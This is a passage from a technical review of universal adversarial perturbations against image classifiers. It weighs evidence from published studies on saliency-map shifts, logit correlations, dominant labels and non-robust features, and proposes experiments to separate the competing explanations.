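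Their control with random noise is at least as important here. After they added or subtracted 8 units at random, less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 most salient pixels were the same as in the clean map. That is still far more than the roughly 2 per cent expected by chance in a 224 by 224 pixel image, and the noise hardly changed the overall shape of the maps. But a researcher who measured the same overlap after an adversarial attack, without a noise control, could easily conclude that the change in salient pixels caused the error.

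A saliency map describes one exact input, and the network's sensitivity can differ between two nearly identical pictures, so Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the maps are wrong. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash, in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, add that the perturbation may have strengthened evidence for the same label elsewhere in the picture. In either case the shift would be real but wouldn't cause an error.

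These perturbations were image-specific. Ehsani Oskouie and Farnia (2022), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Susceptible to Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, computed universal ones aimed at gradient-based maps. They normalised each map, which removes its overall strength, and averaged a dissimilarity score between the clean and perturbed maps over the test pictures. A higher score means a larger change. They did not hold the labels fixed, but they reported how many labels changed for every perturbation in the table except the ordinary universal one. The table gives the map change for simple gradient maps, followed by the fooling rate:

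| Perturbation | VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | MobileNet, Tiny-ImageNet | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | MobileNet, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pattern of random noise | 0.407; 1.2% | 0.665; 3.9% | 0.274; 0.6% | 0.485; 1.2% |
| Universal, aimed at labels | 0.540; not reported | 0.699; not reported | 0.372; not reported | 0.587; not reported |
| Universal, aimed at maps | 0.598; 5.3% | 0.719; 10.3% | 0.439; 2.5% | 0.641; 4.8% |
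| Image-specific, aimed at maps | 0.777; 76.6% | 0.783; 92.6% | 0.590; 34.1% | 0.710; 30.3% |

In all four columns, the universal perturbation aimed at maps changed them more than the one aimed at labels did, yet it fooled the network on at most about a tenth of the pictures. The fooled pictures are too few to account for the change in the maps. For VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, the perturbation changed the maps by 0.191 more than noise did, and 5.3 per cent of the pictures got new labels. If those pictures had produced all of the excess, their maps would have had to change by an average of about 3.6 more than under noise. Even the image-specific attack changed maps by an average of only 0.777.

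Noise of the same size also changed the maps 74 to 95 per cent as much as the ordinary universal perturbation did, but it changed hardly any labels. Most of the shift in these maps is therefore unrelated to the error. The rest might be related, but these averages can't show whether it is.

The last row of the table suggests that maps and labels are not independent. The image-specific attack targeted only the maps, but it also changed 77 and 93 per cent of the labels on Tiny-ImageNet. If the map depends on the predicted class, changing the label may be an efficient way to change the map, as in the dog and wardrobe example.

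In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a taxonomy of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) collect similar results for saliency maps, gradients multiplied by the input, and Grad-CAM. They summarise earlier constructions in which a small perturbation barely changes the prediction but greatly changes the map, and offer no proof of their own. They explain this the same way as the two-pixel example does, by noting that a ReLU network's score changes gradually with the input while its gradient jumps.

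The taxonomy also reports that some maps are poor evidence about a network even without an attack. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two methods that discard negative values on the way back through the network, failed a test in which experimenters replaced the trained weights with random ones. Their maps did not change substantially, as maps that explained the network should have. The saliency maps of Kotyan and Vargas discard negative values in a similar way, so what they appeared to show about attention may partly reflect the outlines in the picture. Different methods also often disagree. In a comparison of six methods that Sarpong and Commey cite, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They note that some disagreement is expected because the methods compute different quantities.

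### Errors with little visible shift

Conversely, an attack can change the label without changing the map much. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) made image-specific attacks of this kind against two networks and four attribution methods, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Between 96 and 100 per cent of the attacks produced the chosen label. The intersection over union of the salient regions before and after the attack (the area they share divided by the area that at least one of them covers) averaged above 0.5 for every method. The attacks could also place the salient region in a randomly chosen patch with almost no loss of success. Since an attacker can choose both the label and the position of the salient region, that position in the measured map can't be what determines the label.

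For universal perturbations the evidence is weaker. Ning, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Interpretations*, looked for single patterns that fool the classifier on most pictures while keeping the maps close to the clean ones. On ImageNet, with the usual ℓ2 budget of 2,000, their patterns had fooling rates of 76 to 85 per cent on ResNet18 and DenseNet121. These are the results for DenseNet121, with the 2017 method for comparison and the better of two joint patterns for each kind of map:

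| Attribution method | Ordinary pattern: fooling rate | Ordinary pattern: map overlap | Joint pattern: fooling rate | Joint pattern: map overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class activation mapping | 78.4% | 0.52 | 76.6% | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 78.4% | 0.36 | 77.5% | 0.51 |
| RTS | 78.4% | 0.68 | 77.3% | 0.74 |

Overlap is again intersection over union. Two regions of equal area share about 53 per cent of that area at a value of 0.36, and about 68 per cent at 0.51. By this measure the joint patterns' maps moved a good deal, although Ning and colleagues describe them as indistinguishable from clean ones to the eye. The study does establish that patterns with nearly the same fooling rate can move the map by different amounts.

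The columns for the ordinary pattern are useful because measurements of how far an ordinary universal perturbation moves a saliency map are rare. The measured movement depends heavily on the method used to produce the map. On the same network, the salient region kept roughly half its area according to Grad-CAM and about four fifths according to RTS, a separately trained network that predicts the map from the picture. Ning and colleagues did not report how far random noise would move these maps, so we can't tell how much of the movement is related to the error.

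Their clearest case of an error without a shift comes from chest X-rays classified as "pneumonia" or "normal". A joint pattern changed DenseNet121's label on 76 per cent of them, yet the overlap of the RTS maps was 0.85, which means that regions of equal size would share about 92 per cent of their area. With only two classes, though, the same part of the lung could well be the evidence for either label. RTS is also the least directly tied of the three methods to the classifier's own activations.

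### When the map misses the cause

An unchanged map could mean that the network still relies on the same regions, or that the map fails to show which regions the network relies on. Patches make it possible to tell these apart. Subramanya and colleagues pasted an opaque square of 64 by 64 pixels, covering 8.2 per cent of the picture, into a corner of each picture and changed nothing else, so the square must have caused the new label.

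One set of patches was optimised only to make the classifier output a chosen label, and a second set was also optimised to keep Grad-CAM's heat for that label off the patch. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images with a VGG19 network, the first set produced the chosen label 99.98 per cent of the time, and 76 per cent of the heat fell on the patch. The second set produced it 78 per cent of the time, with only 7 per cent of the heat on the patch, which is less than if the heat were spread evenly over the image. Grad-CAM therefore mostly highlighted regions outside the patch, even though the patch was known to cause the error.

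The same was true of universal patches. For each of the 20 classes in the PASCAL VOC collection, Subramanya and colleagues made one patch that works on many pictures. The versions designed to hide from Grad-CAM never had more than 3.7 per cent of its heat, and for 19 of the 20 classes they succeeded on at least 84 per cent of pictures. Grad-CAM can evidently miss a cause even when nobody has tried to hide it, because two of the ordinary patches also had almost no heat. The "bus" patch worked on 92.6 per cent of pictures with 0.0 per cent of the heat, and the "potted plant" patch worked on 98.7 per cent with 1.1 per cent.

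A method that blacks out one small part of the picture at a time, like the one Xu and colleagues used, did better. In the same experiments on PASCAL VOC, it placed 80 per cent of its heat on an ordinary patch and 32 per cent on a hidden one. The lower figure is still about four times the patch's share of the picture, though Subramanya and colleagues present the fall as a success for the attack. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks hidden from one attribution method rarely stay hidden from another. Compared with an ordinary attack, their attack on class activation mapping changed that map 77 per cent less, but changed the RTS map only about 41 per cent less. Both results suggest that hiding an attack works more by exploiting the weaknesses of a particular map than by preserving the network's normal computation.

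This reasoning doesn't carry over to perturbations that cover the whole picture, as Subramanya and colleagues acknowledge, because there is no known location that the map could fail to highlight. They tested full-picture attacks of up to 8 units per pixel and drew the Grad-CAM map for the original class before and after the attack, which avoids comparing different classes. After an ordinary PGD attack, the clean and attacked maps shared 77 per cent of their heat. The error rate when using the map to locate the object rose only from 66.7 to 67.7 per cent. Kotyan and Vargas had seen strong distortion of the true class's map after the same kind of attack on much smaller pictures. The ImageNet result is a measurement on about 5,000 pictures and deserves more weight, though a locating method that fails two times in three even on clean pictures is an imprecise measure.

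A shift in the measured map is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for an error. This doesn't refute the salient-region explanation for ordinary universal perturbations. Attackers had to search for patterns that leave the map in place, and their existence doesn't show that ordinary perturbations work the same way. The patch experiments also show that the evidence the network actually uses can move while the map stays the same. But the results remove most of the support that before-and-after heat maps seemed to give the explanation, because harmless noise can produce much of the same shift.

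### An experiment that could decide

The obvious next step is to measure both pixel statistics and salient regions on the same perturbed images. A limited search found no study that does this for universal perturbations, though one may exist. Detector studies and attribution studies have used different networks, images and attacks, so their results can't be combined to show which measure better predicts an error.

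A first experiment would need only one universal perturbation and a few thousand photographs. About one picture in five keeps its label despite receiving the same perturbation, so these resistant pictures can serve as a control group. For every picture, the experimenter would record changes in the histogram, frequency spectrum and estimated likelihood, and in the attention maps for the old and new classes. At least one of the maps should come from covering parts of the picture. Random noise of equal magnitude and a universal perturbation designed to change the maps would be further controls. If the map for the original class shifted as much in the resistant pictures as in the fooled ones, the shift would be a by-product. If pixel statistics changed equally in both groups, they could not explain why only one group was fooled.

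Even a clear difference between the groups would only be a correlation. To test for a cause, the experimenter has to change the network's internal state. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes accordingly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives a simple example with a vision transformer trained to count objects. The model's answer for a one-object picture changed from 1 to 2 after the middle-layer activation of one object in a two-object picture was copied into the run. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes related work that inserts the internal representation of an image patch into a neutral context to estimate how much the patch contributes.

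For universal perturbations, patching could separate where the evidence is from what it is evidence for. At each cell of the last convolutional grid, the activations of all the feature maps form a list of numbers. Write that list as *ru*, where *r* is its length and *u* is its direction, meaning the mix of features. Let *r* and *u* come from the clean picture and *r′* and *u′* from the perturbed one. The experimenter builds two hybrids and lets the network finish its computation on each:

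$$\text{location hybrid: } r'_{ij}\,u_{ij},\qquad\qquad \text{content hybrid: } r_{ij}\,u'_{ij}$$

The location hybrid combines each cell's clean mix of features with its strength in the perturbed picture. If the perturbation works by weakening the cells on the dog and strengthening those on the carpet, this hybrid should get the wrong label. The content hybrid combines each cell's clean strength with its perturbed mix. In a cell where the evidence for "cat" and "frog" changes from 5 and 1 to 1 and 5, only the mix changes and the strength stays the same, so the content hybrid should produce "frog" and the location hybrid should still produce "cat".

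Such hybrids may contain combinations of activations that no real picture produces, and a network might mislabel them for that reason alone. Building the same hybrids from pictures with random noise would show how often such mislabeling occurs. The experimenter should also repeat the test at earlier layers, because a shift in location at those layers could become a change of content at later ones.

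Testing the pixel-statistics explanation requires a separate intervention. One could randomly shift the sine waves that make up the universal perturbation relative to one another, keeping the strength of each, and then rescale the result to the original length. This would preserve the shape of the frequency spectrum but destroy local forms, such as the coral-like texture of some universal perturbations. If the new pattern fooled the network nearly as often as the original, the spectrum would be enough to explain most of the errors. If it fooled the network no more often than noise, a pixel-statistics explanation would need a statistic that depends on how the waves line up.

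## Does the perturbation carry features that outweigh the image?

In *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) proposed that a universal perturbation contains features the network recognises on their own, such as those of a sea lion, and that the photograph acts as noise to those features. On this account, thousands of photographs get the same wrong label because the network is mostly classifying the same perturbation. The pixel-statistics and salient-region explanations instead treat the photograph as the signal and the perturbation as something that spoils it.

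### Comparing the logits

Zhang and colleagues give the network three inputs in turn: the image *a*, the perturbation *b* by itself, and their sum *c*. They keep every logit, 1,000 of them for an ImageNet network, because they take the whole list as a description of the features the network has found. They then compute the Pearson correlation between the logits of the sum and the logits of each part. For the image it is

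$$r(L_a,L_c)=\frac{\sum_k (L_{a,k}-\bar L_a)(L_{c,k}-\bar L_c)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (L_{a,k}-\bar L_a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (L_{c,k}-\bar L_c)^2}}$$

where $L_{a,k}$ is the logit of class *k* for the image alone and $\bar L_a$ is the average over all classes. The correlation is 1 if the two lists rise and fall together exactly, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The part with the higher correlation counts as the larger contributor to the network's response.

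Suppose a network has only four classes and produces these logits:

| Input | Dog | Cat | Sea lion | Wardrobe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image alone | 8 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Perturbation alone | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Subtracting each row's average leaves the vectors (6, −1, −2, −3) for the image, (−3, −2, 6, −1) for the perturbation and (−1.75, −1.75, 5.25, −1.75) for the sum. Multiplying the image's values by the sum's, class by class, and adding the products gives −14. The same calculation for the perturbation gives 42. Dividing each total by the product of the two vectors' lengths (42.9 in both cases) gives the sum's correlation with the image, −0.33, and with the perturbation, 0.98. The network labels the sum "sea lion", and one can hardly tell from its logits that the picture contains a dog.

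To test the measure, Zhang and colleagues summed each of 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and ran VGG19 on the sums. In 445 cases, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and the correlations correctly indicated which one in 96 per cent of those cases. In the other 555, the network gave a third label, and the two correlations were closer together.

### Universal and image-specific perturbations

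Zhang and colleagues, in the *Supplementary Material* to that paper, give the correlations for three pictures on three networks. Each cell below has the sum's correlation with the picture, followed by its correlation with the added pattern:

| Added pattern | Lorikeet, VGG19 | Space shuttle, ResNet152 | Water tower, AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.97; 0.21 | 0.97; 0.24 | 0.92; 0.56 |
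| Universal, untargeted | 0.14; 0.84 | −0.04; 0.76 | 0.25; 0.62 |
| Universal, targeted | 0.06; 0.95 | −0.12; 0.91 | 0.10; 0.89 |
| Image-specific, untargeted | 0.95; −0.01 | 0.94; −0.11 | 0.98; 0.06 |
| Image-specific, targeted | 0.62; 0.25 | 0.69; 0.17 | 0.42; 0.37 |

When a universal perturbation is added to an image, the network's response is close to its response to the perturbation alone and retains little of the image. Targeted perturbations dominate the response more completely than untargeted ones. With random noise, even strong noise, the image dominates instead. In another test on VGG19, noise with a standard deviation of about 25 units, well above the usual limit of 10, still left a correlation of 0.91 between the responses to the noisy image and the original.

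Image-specific perturbations change the label differently from universal ones. VGG19 relabelled the lorikeet "macaw" although the logits still had a correlation of 0.95 with those of the clean picture. A small change among the highest logits is enough to change the label and barely affects the correlation. The logits for the image-specific perturbation alone have almost no correlation with those for the perturbed picture, because the perturbation works only together with the picture it was made for. This supports the 2021 survey's warning against explaining universal and image-specific perturbations in the same way.

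The correlation analysis by Zhang and colleagues assumes that the logits of two independent inputs are practically uncorrelated, but this can't be true of the water tower and the noise on AlexNet. The logits of their sum correlate at 0.92 with those of one and 0.56 with those of the other, so the two must correlate with each other at 0.19 or more. Some classes may get higher logits than others whatever the input. Correlations of 0.2 therefore mean very little, but this effect can't explain the large gap between 0.06 and 0.95.

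On this account, some pictures may keep their labels because their own features outweigh the perturbation's. In one such picture, a pineapple, Zhang and colleagues found that the logits kept a correlation of 0.96 with the clean ones under an untargeted universal perturbation and 0.85 under a targeted one. The pineapple also outweighed a photograph of a jeep when they added the two together. This is only one example, but their 2021 paper on data-free perturbations is consistent with it, since many of the same pictures resisted different perturbations, even ones computed for different networks. Of the 1,309 pictures that resisted a perturbation computed for VGG16, 962 also resisted one computed for VGG19.

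### Perturbations computed from unrelated pictures

If photographs are only background, it should hardly matter which ones an attacker uses to compute the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues tested this with targeted universal perturbations. Their procedure raises the target class's logit on batches of 32 pictures, but stops raising it for any picture where the target already leads every other class by a set margin. After each of 1,000 steps, it brings the perturbation back within the budget of 10 units. The procedure doesn't require the pictures to show any of the classifier's classes.

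They used ImageNet itself, two collections of everyday objects (MS-COCO and Pascal VOC), and Places365, a collection of scenes. The table gives the targeted success rate on ImageNet pictures, averaged over eight target classes:

| Network | ImageNet | MS-COCO | Pascal VOC | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 48.6% | 47.2% | 46.9% | 42.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 59.9% | 59.8% | 58.9% | 60.0% |
| VGG16 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 73.4% |
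| VGG19 | 71.6% | 68.8% | 68.8% | 64.5% |
| ResNet152 | 66.3% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 62.5% |

The unrelated pictures did nearly as well as the original ones. Much of the shortfall for VGG19 comes from one target, "fig", for which Places365 gave 24.3 per cent and ImageNet 74.4. In a separate experiment on VGG16, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of pictures:

| Pictures used | ImageNet | Places365 |
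|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 53.1% |
| 1,000 | 81.6% | 81.7% |
| All | 82.6% | 83.5% |

With 1,000 pictures or more, the source makes no real difference, as the account predicts. But if both collections were interchangeable noise, ten scenes should also have worked about as well as ten ImageNet pictures, and they did far worse. Those ten scenes may have been an unlucky draw, although even a hundred scenes did clearly worse than ten ImageNet pictures.

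The background used to compute a perturbation matters too. Zhang and colleagues also computed "sea lion" perturbations on plain white images and on Gaussian noise. VGG19 labelled the white-background pattern "sea lion" on its own, but adding that pattern to photographs produced the label only 0.1 per cent of the time. The pattern computed on noise never produced it, and VGG19 labelled that pattern itself "zebra". A network can therefore recognise features in a pattern alone but not when the pattern is added to a photograph. A universal perturbation needs features that remain recognisable among the edges and textures of photographs, and finding them apparently requires background images with similar edges and textures. Jigsaw images worked far better than noise.

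The test result supports this account, but other accounts could also explain it. Places365 pictures have the usual statistics of photographs, and a classifier's decision boundaries around them may be much like those around ImageNet pictures. The result does rule out any explanation in which the perturbation depends on the particular objects in the pictures used to compute it.

### Why so many images get the same wrong label

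Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space, so perturbing an image in many directions would move it into one of them. Zhang and colleagues examined this in 2021 with an untargeted perturbation that changed VGG16's label on 97.4 per cent of pictures. The network called 90.1 per cent of the perturbed pictures "brain coral". If this happened because "brain coral" filled most of the space, random noise should often produce that label too. But under noise strong enough to change 42.7 per cent of the labels, only 50 of the 50,000 pictures became "brain coral", a rate of one in a thousand, which is no more than chance.

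This rules out the simplest version of the large-region idea, but a region could still be large along a few directions that random noise almost never points in.

They attribute the dominant label to the network's classification of the perturbation itself. They ranked the classes by VGG16's logits for the perturbation alone and by its average logits over all the perturbed pictures, and the tops of the two lists matched almost exactly. An untargeted perturbation thus behaves as if it had a target, which the search finds without anyone choosing it. Which label dominates depends on the training pictures. When these all came from one class, the fooling rate barely fell and repeated runs usually led to the same dominant label, but switching to another class led to a new one.

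The search only made the logits of each perturbed picture as different as possible from those of the clean picture. As the fooling rate rose, the perturbed pictures' logits also grew more similar to those of the perturbation alone, although the search did not optimize for this.

Ye, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dominant Patterns*, aimed for that similarity directly. They looked for a small pattern δ that gives the same output with any picture *x* as it does alone:

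$$f(\delta+x)=f(\delta)\quad\text{for all }x,\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le 10$$

In practice they maximised the cosine similarity between the two lists of logits, which compares their directions and ignores their lengths. The objective has no term for changing a label. For VGG19, it produced a regular texture that the network classified as "common iguana" with 100 per cent confidence. The fooling rate was 97.5 per cent, and 92.9 per cent of perturbed pictures were also labelled "common iguana". For VGG16, the dominant label was "sock" with ImageNet pictures, "church" with MS-COCO pictures, and "brain coral" with computer-generated ones, so several labels can evidently dominate the same network.

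Zhang and colleagues had also tried maximising this similarity, but their fooling rate on ResNet152 was 80.2 per cent, compared with 90.2 per cent for their usual objective. Ye and colleagues reached 94.2 per cent on the same network. They ran about 12,500 steps, compared with Zhang and colleagues' 1,000, which may account for much of the difference.

However, the dominance of a single label varies greatly between methods. Ye and colleagues measured how many perturbed images VGG19 assigned to the most common label. The table lists their measurements beside the fooling rates reported for each method. GAP and NAG both train a neural network to generate perturbations.

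| Method | Fooling rate | Share with the most common label |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 procedure | 77.8% | 15.7% |
| GAP | 80.1% | 8.1% |
| NAG | 83.8% | 1.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2020 | 95.0% | 87.3% |
| Dominant pattern | 97.5% | 92.9% |

The hardest result to reconcile with the account is that a perturbation can change the label of about four pictures in five without sending even a tenth of them to any one class. The figure for NAG may be low partly because NAG generates many different perturbations, and pooling several of them would spread out the labels. Pooling can't explain the result for the single pattern from the 2017 procedure, whose most common label covered only about a fifth of the pictures it fooled. The older perturbations might contain a mixture of weaker features, with the photograph helping to determine which one sets the label. Correlating their logits with those of the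 fooled pictures would help settle this.

### The same effect in speech

Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2022) tested the idea on spoken commands in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*. They adapted the 2017 procedure to sound and ran it ten times against a small network that sorts one-second recordings into twelve classes, such as "left", "stop" and "silence". In nine runs, "left" or "unknown" dominated. When they barred the procedure from heading towards "left", "unknown" dominated in nine runs out of ten. When they barred both, "up" dominated in seven runs, "right" in two and "go" in one. The average fooling rate fell from 37.9 to 33.8 per cent, so perturbations seem to work better when they push recordings towards some classes than towards others.

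They also classified a million random inputs, and the network labeled every one "silence", which was never a dominant label. This is further evidence against the large-region idea, although these random samples are nothing like speech.

In their most useful experiment, Vadillo and colleagues started from faint random noise, without a recording, and adjusted it until the network was as confident as possible that the noise belonged to a chosen class. They did this 100 times for each class and then added the resulting patterns to real recordings. The patterns for "left" fooled the network on 32.6 per cent of recordings on average and those for "unknown" on 30.3 per cent, compared with 16.9 to 25.5 per cent for the other classes. When a pattern fooled the network, the network nearly always assigned the recording to that pattern's class.

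This is better causal evidence than a correlation, because the search optimized only for recognition of the pattern by itself. The two classes that had dominated before produced the most effective patterns, which fits the order of dominance. Vadillo and colleagues conclude that a class dominates when the network is especially sensitive to its features, though a geometric explanation also fits their results.

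The speech result may not carry over to photographs. In the white-background experiment, which was much the same test for images, the pattern recognised as "sea lion" changed 37 per cent of VGG19's labels, but almost never to "sea lion". Photographs full of texture and a choice of 1,000 classes are perhaps a harder setting than twelve spoken commands.

### Where the perturbation takes over

The logits show only the end of the computation, so Zhang and colleagues compared activations layer by layer in VGG16 to see where the perturbation starts to dominate. They averaged each feature map over the picture. The activations for the perturbed picture were closer to those for the clean picture in the first few layers, but closer to those for the perturbation in most later layers, especially near the output. Ye and colleagues found the same gradual shift in VGG19 over 10,000 pictures, using a measure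 that compares the structure of two images.

By their measurements, the perturbation's features had overwhelmed the image's by the end of the convolutional layers, before the part of the network that assigns labels. They confirmed this by keeping VGG19's convolutional layers fixed and training new final layers to classify CIFAR-10 pictures. The perturbation associated with "iguana" in the original network made the new classifier label 99.99 per cent of the pictures "frog". Retraining the final layers changed the label but did not recover the pictures' features, which were already lost.

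Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025), in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked at how evenly the activity in a layer is spread over its units. They turn the layer's activations into shares $p_k$ that add up to 1, using the softmax function, and compute the entropy

$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$$

Low entropy means that a few units account for most of the activity. For example, with four units, equal shares of the activity give an entropy of 1.39, while shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give 0.17.

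Sun and colleagues measured this entropy for clean pictures, the same pictures with a targeted universal perturbation, and the perturbation alone. On ResNet50, clean and perturbed pictures had similar entropies in the early layers and began to differ in the middle layers. In the deep layers, the perturbed pictures had clearly lower entropy, close to that of the perturbation alone. Similar entropies don't prove that the same units are active, but the layer comparisons on the VGG networks also suggest that the perturbation outweighs the image.

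Low entropy is probably a result of the perturbation outweighing the image, not the reason the attack works. Sun and colleagues computed further perturbations for ResNet50 with a penalty for lowering entropy. Clean images had an entropy of 7.1. An ordinary perturbation reduced it to 5.62 and had a targeted success rate of 76.4 per cent, while a penalised one left it at 7.07 and succeeded 75.9 per cent of the time. On VGG19, images with untargeted perturbations also did not differ clearly in entropy from clean ones.

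The defence in the paper's title retrains a network on correctly labelled pictures altered to have low entropy. Across seven networks, it cut the average targeted success rate from 79.4 to 2.8 per cent. This result offers only limited causal support, because on ResNet50 the retraining also stopped the perturbations that had left the entropy normal. The retraining must therefore do something more general than correct an imbalance between units.

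### Attention, pixel statistics and a missing step

If the network is mostly classifying the perturbation, any shift in attention is a result of that. The heat map for "sea lion" would be bright wherever the sea lion features are strongest, and it should look much the same for the perturbation alone as for the perturbation added to an image of a dog or a truck. Nobody seems to have compared these maps. If the perturbation's features are spread across the whole image, the map might have no distinct bright spot, but the label would still change.

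On this account, pixel statistics matter only where they form features the network recognises. That would explain why noise of the same size has so little effect, and why the same texture harms some networks more than others.

The account does not explain why features this faint should outweigh a photograph. Adding a real photograph of a sea lion, dimmed to the same strength, to a photograph of a dog would presumably not make the network label the dog a sea lion. Calling the perturbation's features dominant only describes the network's response, which is what needs explaining. The perturbation might consist of non-robust features, which help predict labels but which a small change can reverse. Or the decision boundaries might curve so that a short step in the same direction takes most photographs across one.

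## Which parts of the perturbation do the work?

If a universal perturbation carries its own features, it should be possible to locate them in the pattern. Park and colleagues tried this in 2021, in the closest study so far of what is salient in the perturbation itself rather than in the perturbed image. They also tested how much a new network can learn from such features.

Park and colleagues used ten broad classes, such as "bird", "dog" and "truck", each made up of six ImageNet classes. Their main network, a ResNet-18, labelled 95.7 per cent of clean test pictures correctly. They used PGD to compute both the universal and the image-specific perturbations, all of which were targeted. The only difference was whether they optimised a pattern on many pictures or on one, so the choice of algorithm can't explain differences in the results. The ℓ2 budget was 6.0 for pixel values between 0 and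 1, or about 1,530 on the 0 to 255 scale. The ℓ∞ budget was 8 units.

The universal perturbations contained recognisable shapes, including birds, the heads of dogs and cats, and the outlines of cars and trucks, while the image-specific ones looked like noise even when magnified.

### Patches tested alone

Park and colleagues tested whether the shapes people notice in a universal perturbation are also the parts that affect the network. They cut 64 patches of 80 by 80 pixels from random places in each perturbation. Each patch covered about an eighth of a 224 by 224 image. They tested each patch on its own and recorded how often the network gave the target label. The most effective patches were easier to recognise as the target class than the least effective ones.

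Differences in strength could have produced this result. An ℓ2 budget limits the total length of the perturbation, so the search concentrates changes where they are most useful, and some patches end up much stronger than others. A stronger patch might succeed more often only because it changes the picture more. Park and colleagues therefore scaled every ℓ2 patch up to the length of the largest, and the recognisable patches still did best. The ℓ∞ patches needed no scaling because they already had similar lengths. In another test with a "bird" perturbation, the more recognisable patches were more effective at every strength.

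Patches of equal length had very different effects, so what the pattern looks like must matter. This counts against any pixel-statistics explanation that depends only on how much the image has changed.

The less effective patches still contribute. When Park and colleagues blanked them out of ℓ∞ perturbations or replaced them with copies of the most effective patches, the success rate fell.

### Moving the perturbation

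Park and colleagues next shifted the perturbations across 256 test pictures, wrapping them around the edges so that no part was lost. The effect of image-specific perturbations, each tested on its own picture, fell to the chance level of 10 per cent when they were shifted by more than eight pixels. Universal perturbations kept some of their effect after larger shifts.

A short argument explains why they should. Let *T* be a shift, *v* a universal perturbation and *t* its target label. A shifted photograph *T*(*x*) is still much like a photograph, so *v* should usually work on it too. Moving the whole perturbed picture back by the same amount gives *x* + *T*⁻¹(*v*). If the network's label does not depend on position, then

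$$\hat k\big(x+T^{-1}(v)\big)=\hat k\big(T(x)+v\big)=t$$

The shifted perturbation therefore works on the original photograph. Both assumptions are only roughly true, which may be why the tolerance is only partial. The argument also implies that the perturbation tolerates shifts largely because it is universal, so this tolerance is weak evidence that the perturbation resembles anything a person would see.

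*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how the network's architecture affects the perturbation. Small networks were trained to distinguish just two pictures, one with a vertical stripe in the centre and one with a horizontal stripe. The perturbation for a convolutional network had stripes all over the picture, because this type of network responds to a stripe wherever it is. A fully connected network has no built-in tolerance to changes in position, and its perturbation had mainly one stripe in the centre.

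The shift experiment is evidence against the idea that universal perturbations work by disturbing the salient region of each image. If they did, a perturbation's position relative to the dog in one photograph or the truck in another should matter a great deal. Even the image-specific result does not clearly support this idea. An image-specific perturbation shifted by ten pixels still covers nearly all of a large dog but no longer works, so covering the right region is not enough. The perturbation probably has to line up with particular edges and textures.

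Tolerance to shifts may also explain why separately computed patterns in the 2017 experiments looked alike but pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Two patterns made of the same shapes in different places would look similar but have a small inner product. Park and colleagues also doubt that the inner product is a good measure of whether two universal perturbations have the same content.

### Non-robust features and the relabelled dataset

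The recognisable shapes might lead one to expect that universal perturbations contain much of what networks use to classify ordinary pictures. Testing this requires a definition of a feature. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define one as any function *f* that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst allowed perturbation:

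$$\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{v\in\Delta}\,y\,f(x+v)\Big]\ge\gamma>0$$

Here Δ is the set of allowed perturbations. A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. For example, suppose *y f*(*x*) averages 0.3. If an attacker can lower it by 0.5 on every picture, the average becomes −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class and is non-robust. If the attacker can lower it by only 0.1, the feature remains useful and is robust.

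Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether image-specific perturbations contain such features. For each training picture, they picked a random target label and computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network assign that label. They stored the perturbed picture under the target label, so a picture of a dog might be stored as "cat". They then trained a new network on these perturbed pictures and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

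To a person, most of the new training set looks mislabelled. The labels were chosen at random, so the visible objects give almost no information about them and the new network has to learn from the perturbations. It classified 63.3 per cent of clean CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent by chance. In a harder version, every class had a fixed wrong label, so a network that learned from the visible objects would misclassify clean pictures. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The test pictures had no perturbations, so the network must have learned patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of each class.

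Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both versions on CIFAR-10 and obtained 62.0 and 33.4 per cent.

### What universal perturbations teach a network

Park and colleagues ran the random-target version with universal perturbations in place of image-specific ones. They kept only pictures on which the universal perturbation had succeeded, and reduced the image-specific training set to match. The table shows accuracy on clean test pictures, where chance is 10 per cent:

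| Pictures and budget | Image-specific | Universal |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-class ImageNet, ℓ2 of 6.0 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten-class ImageNet, ℓ∞ of 8 units | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 of 1.0 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

The universal perturbations taught the new network something, but far less than the image-specific ones did. To see where the difference arises, Park and colleagues varied the number of pictures on which they optimised each perturbation:

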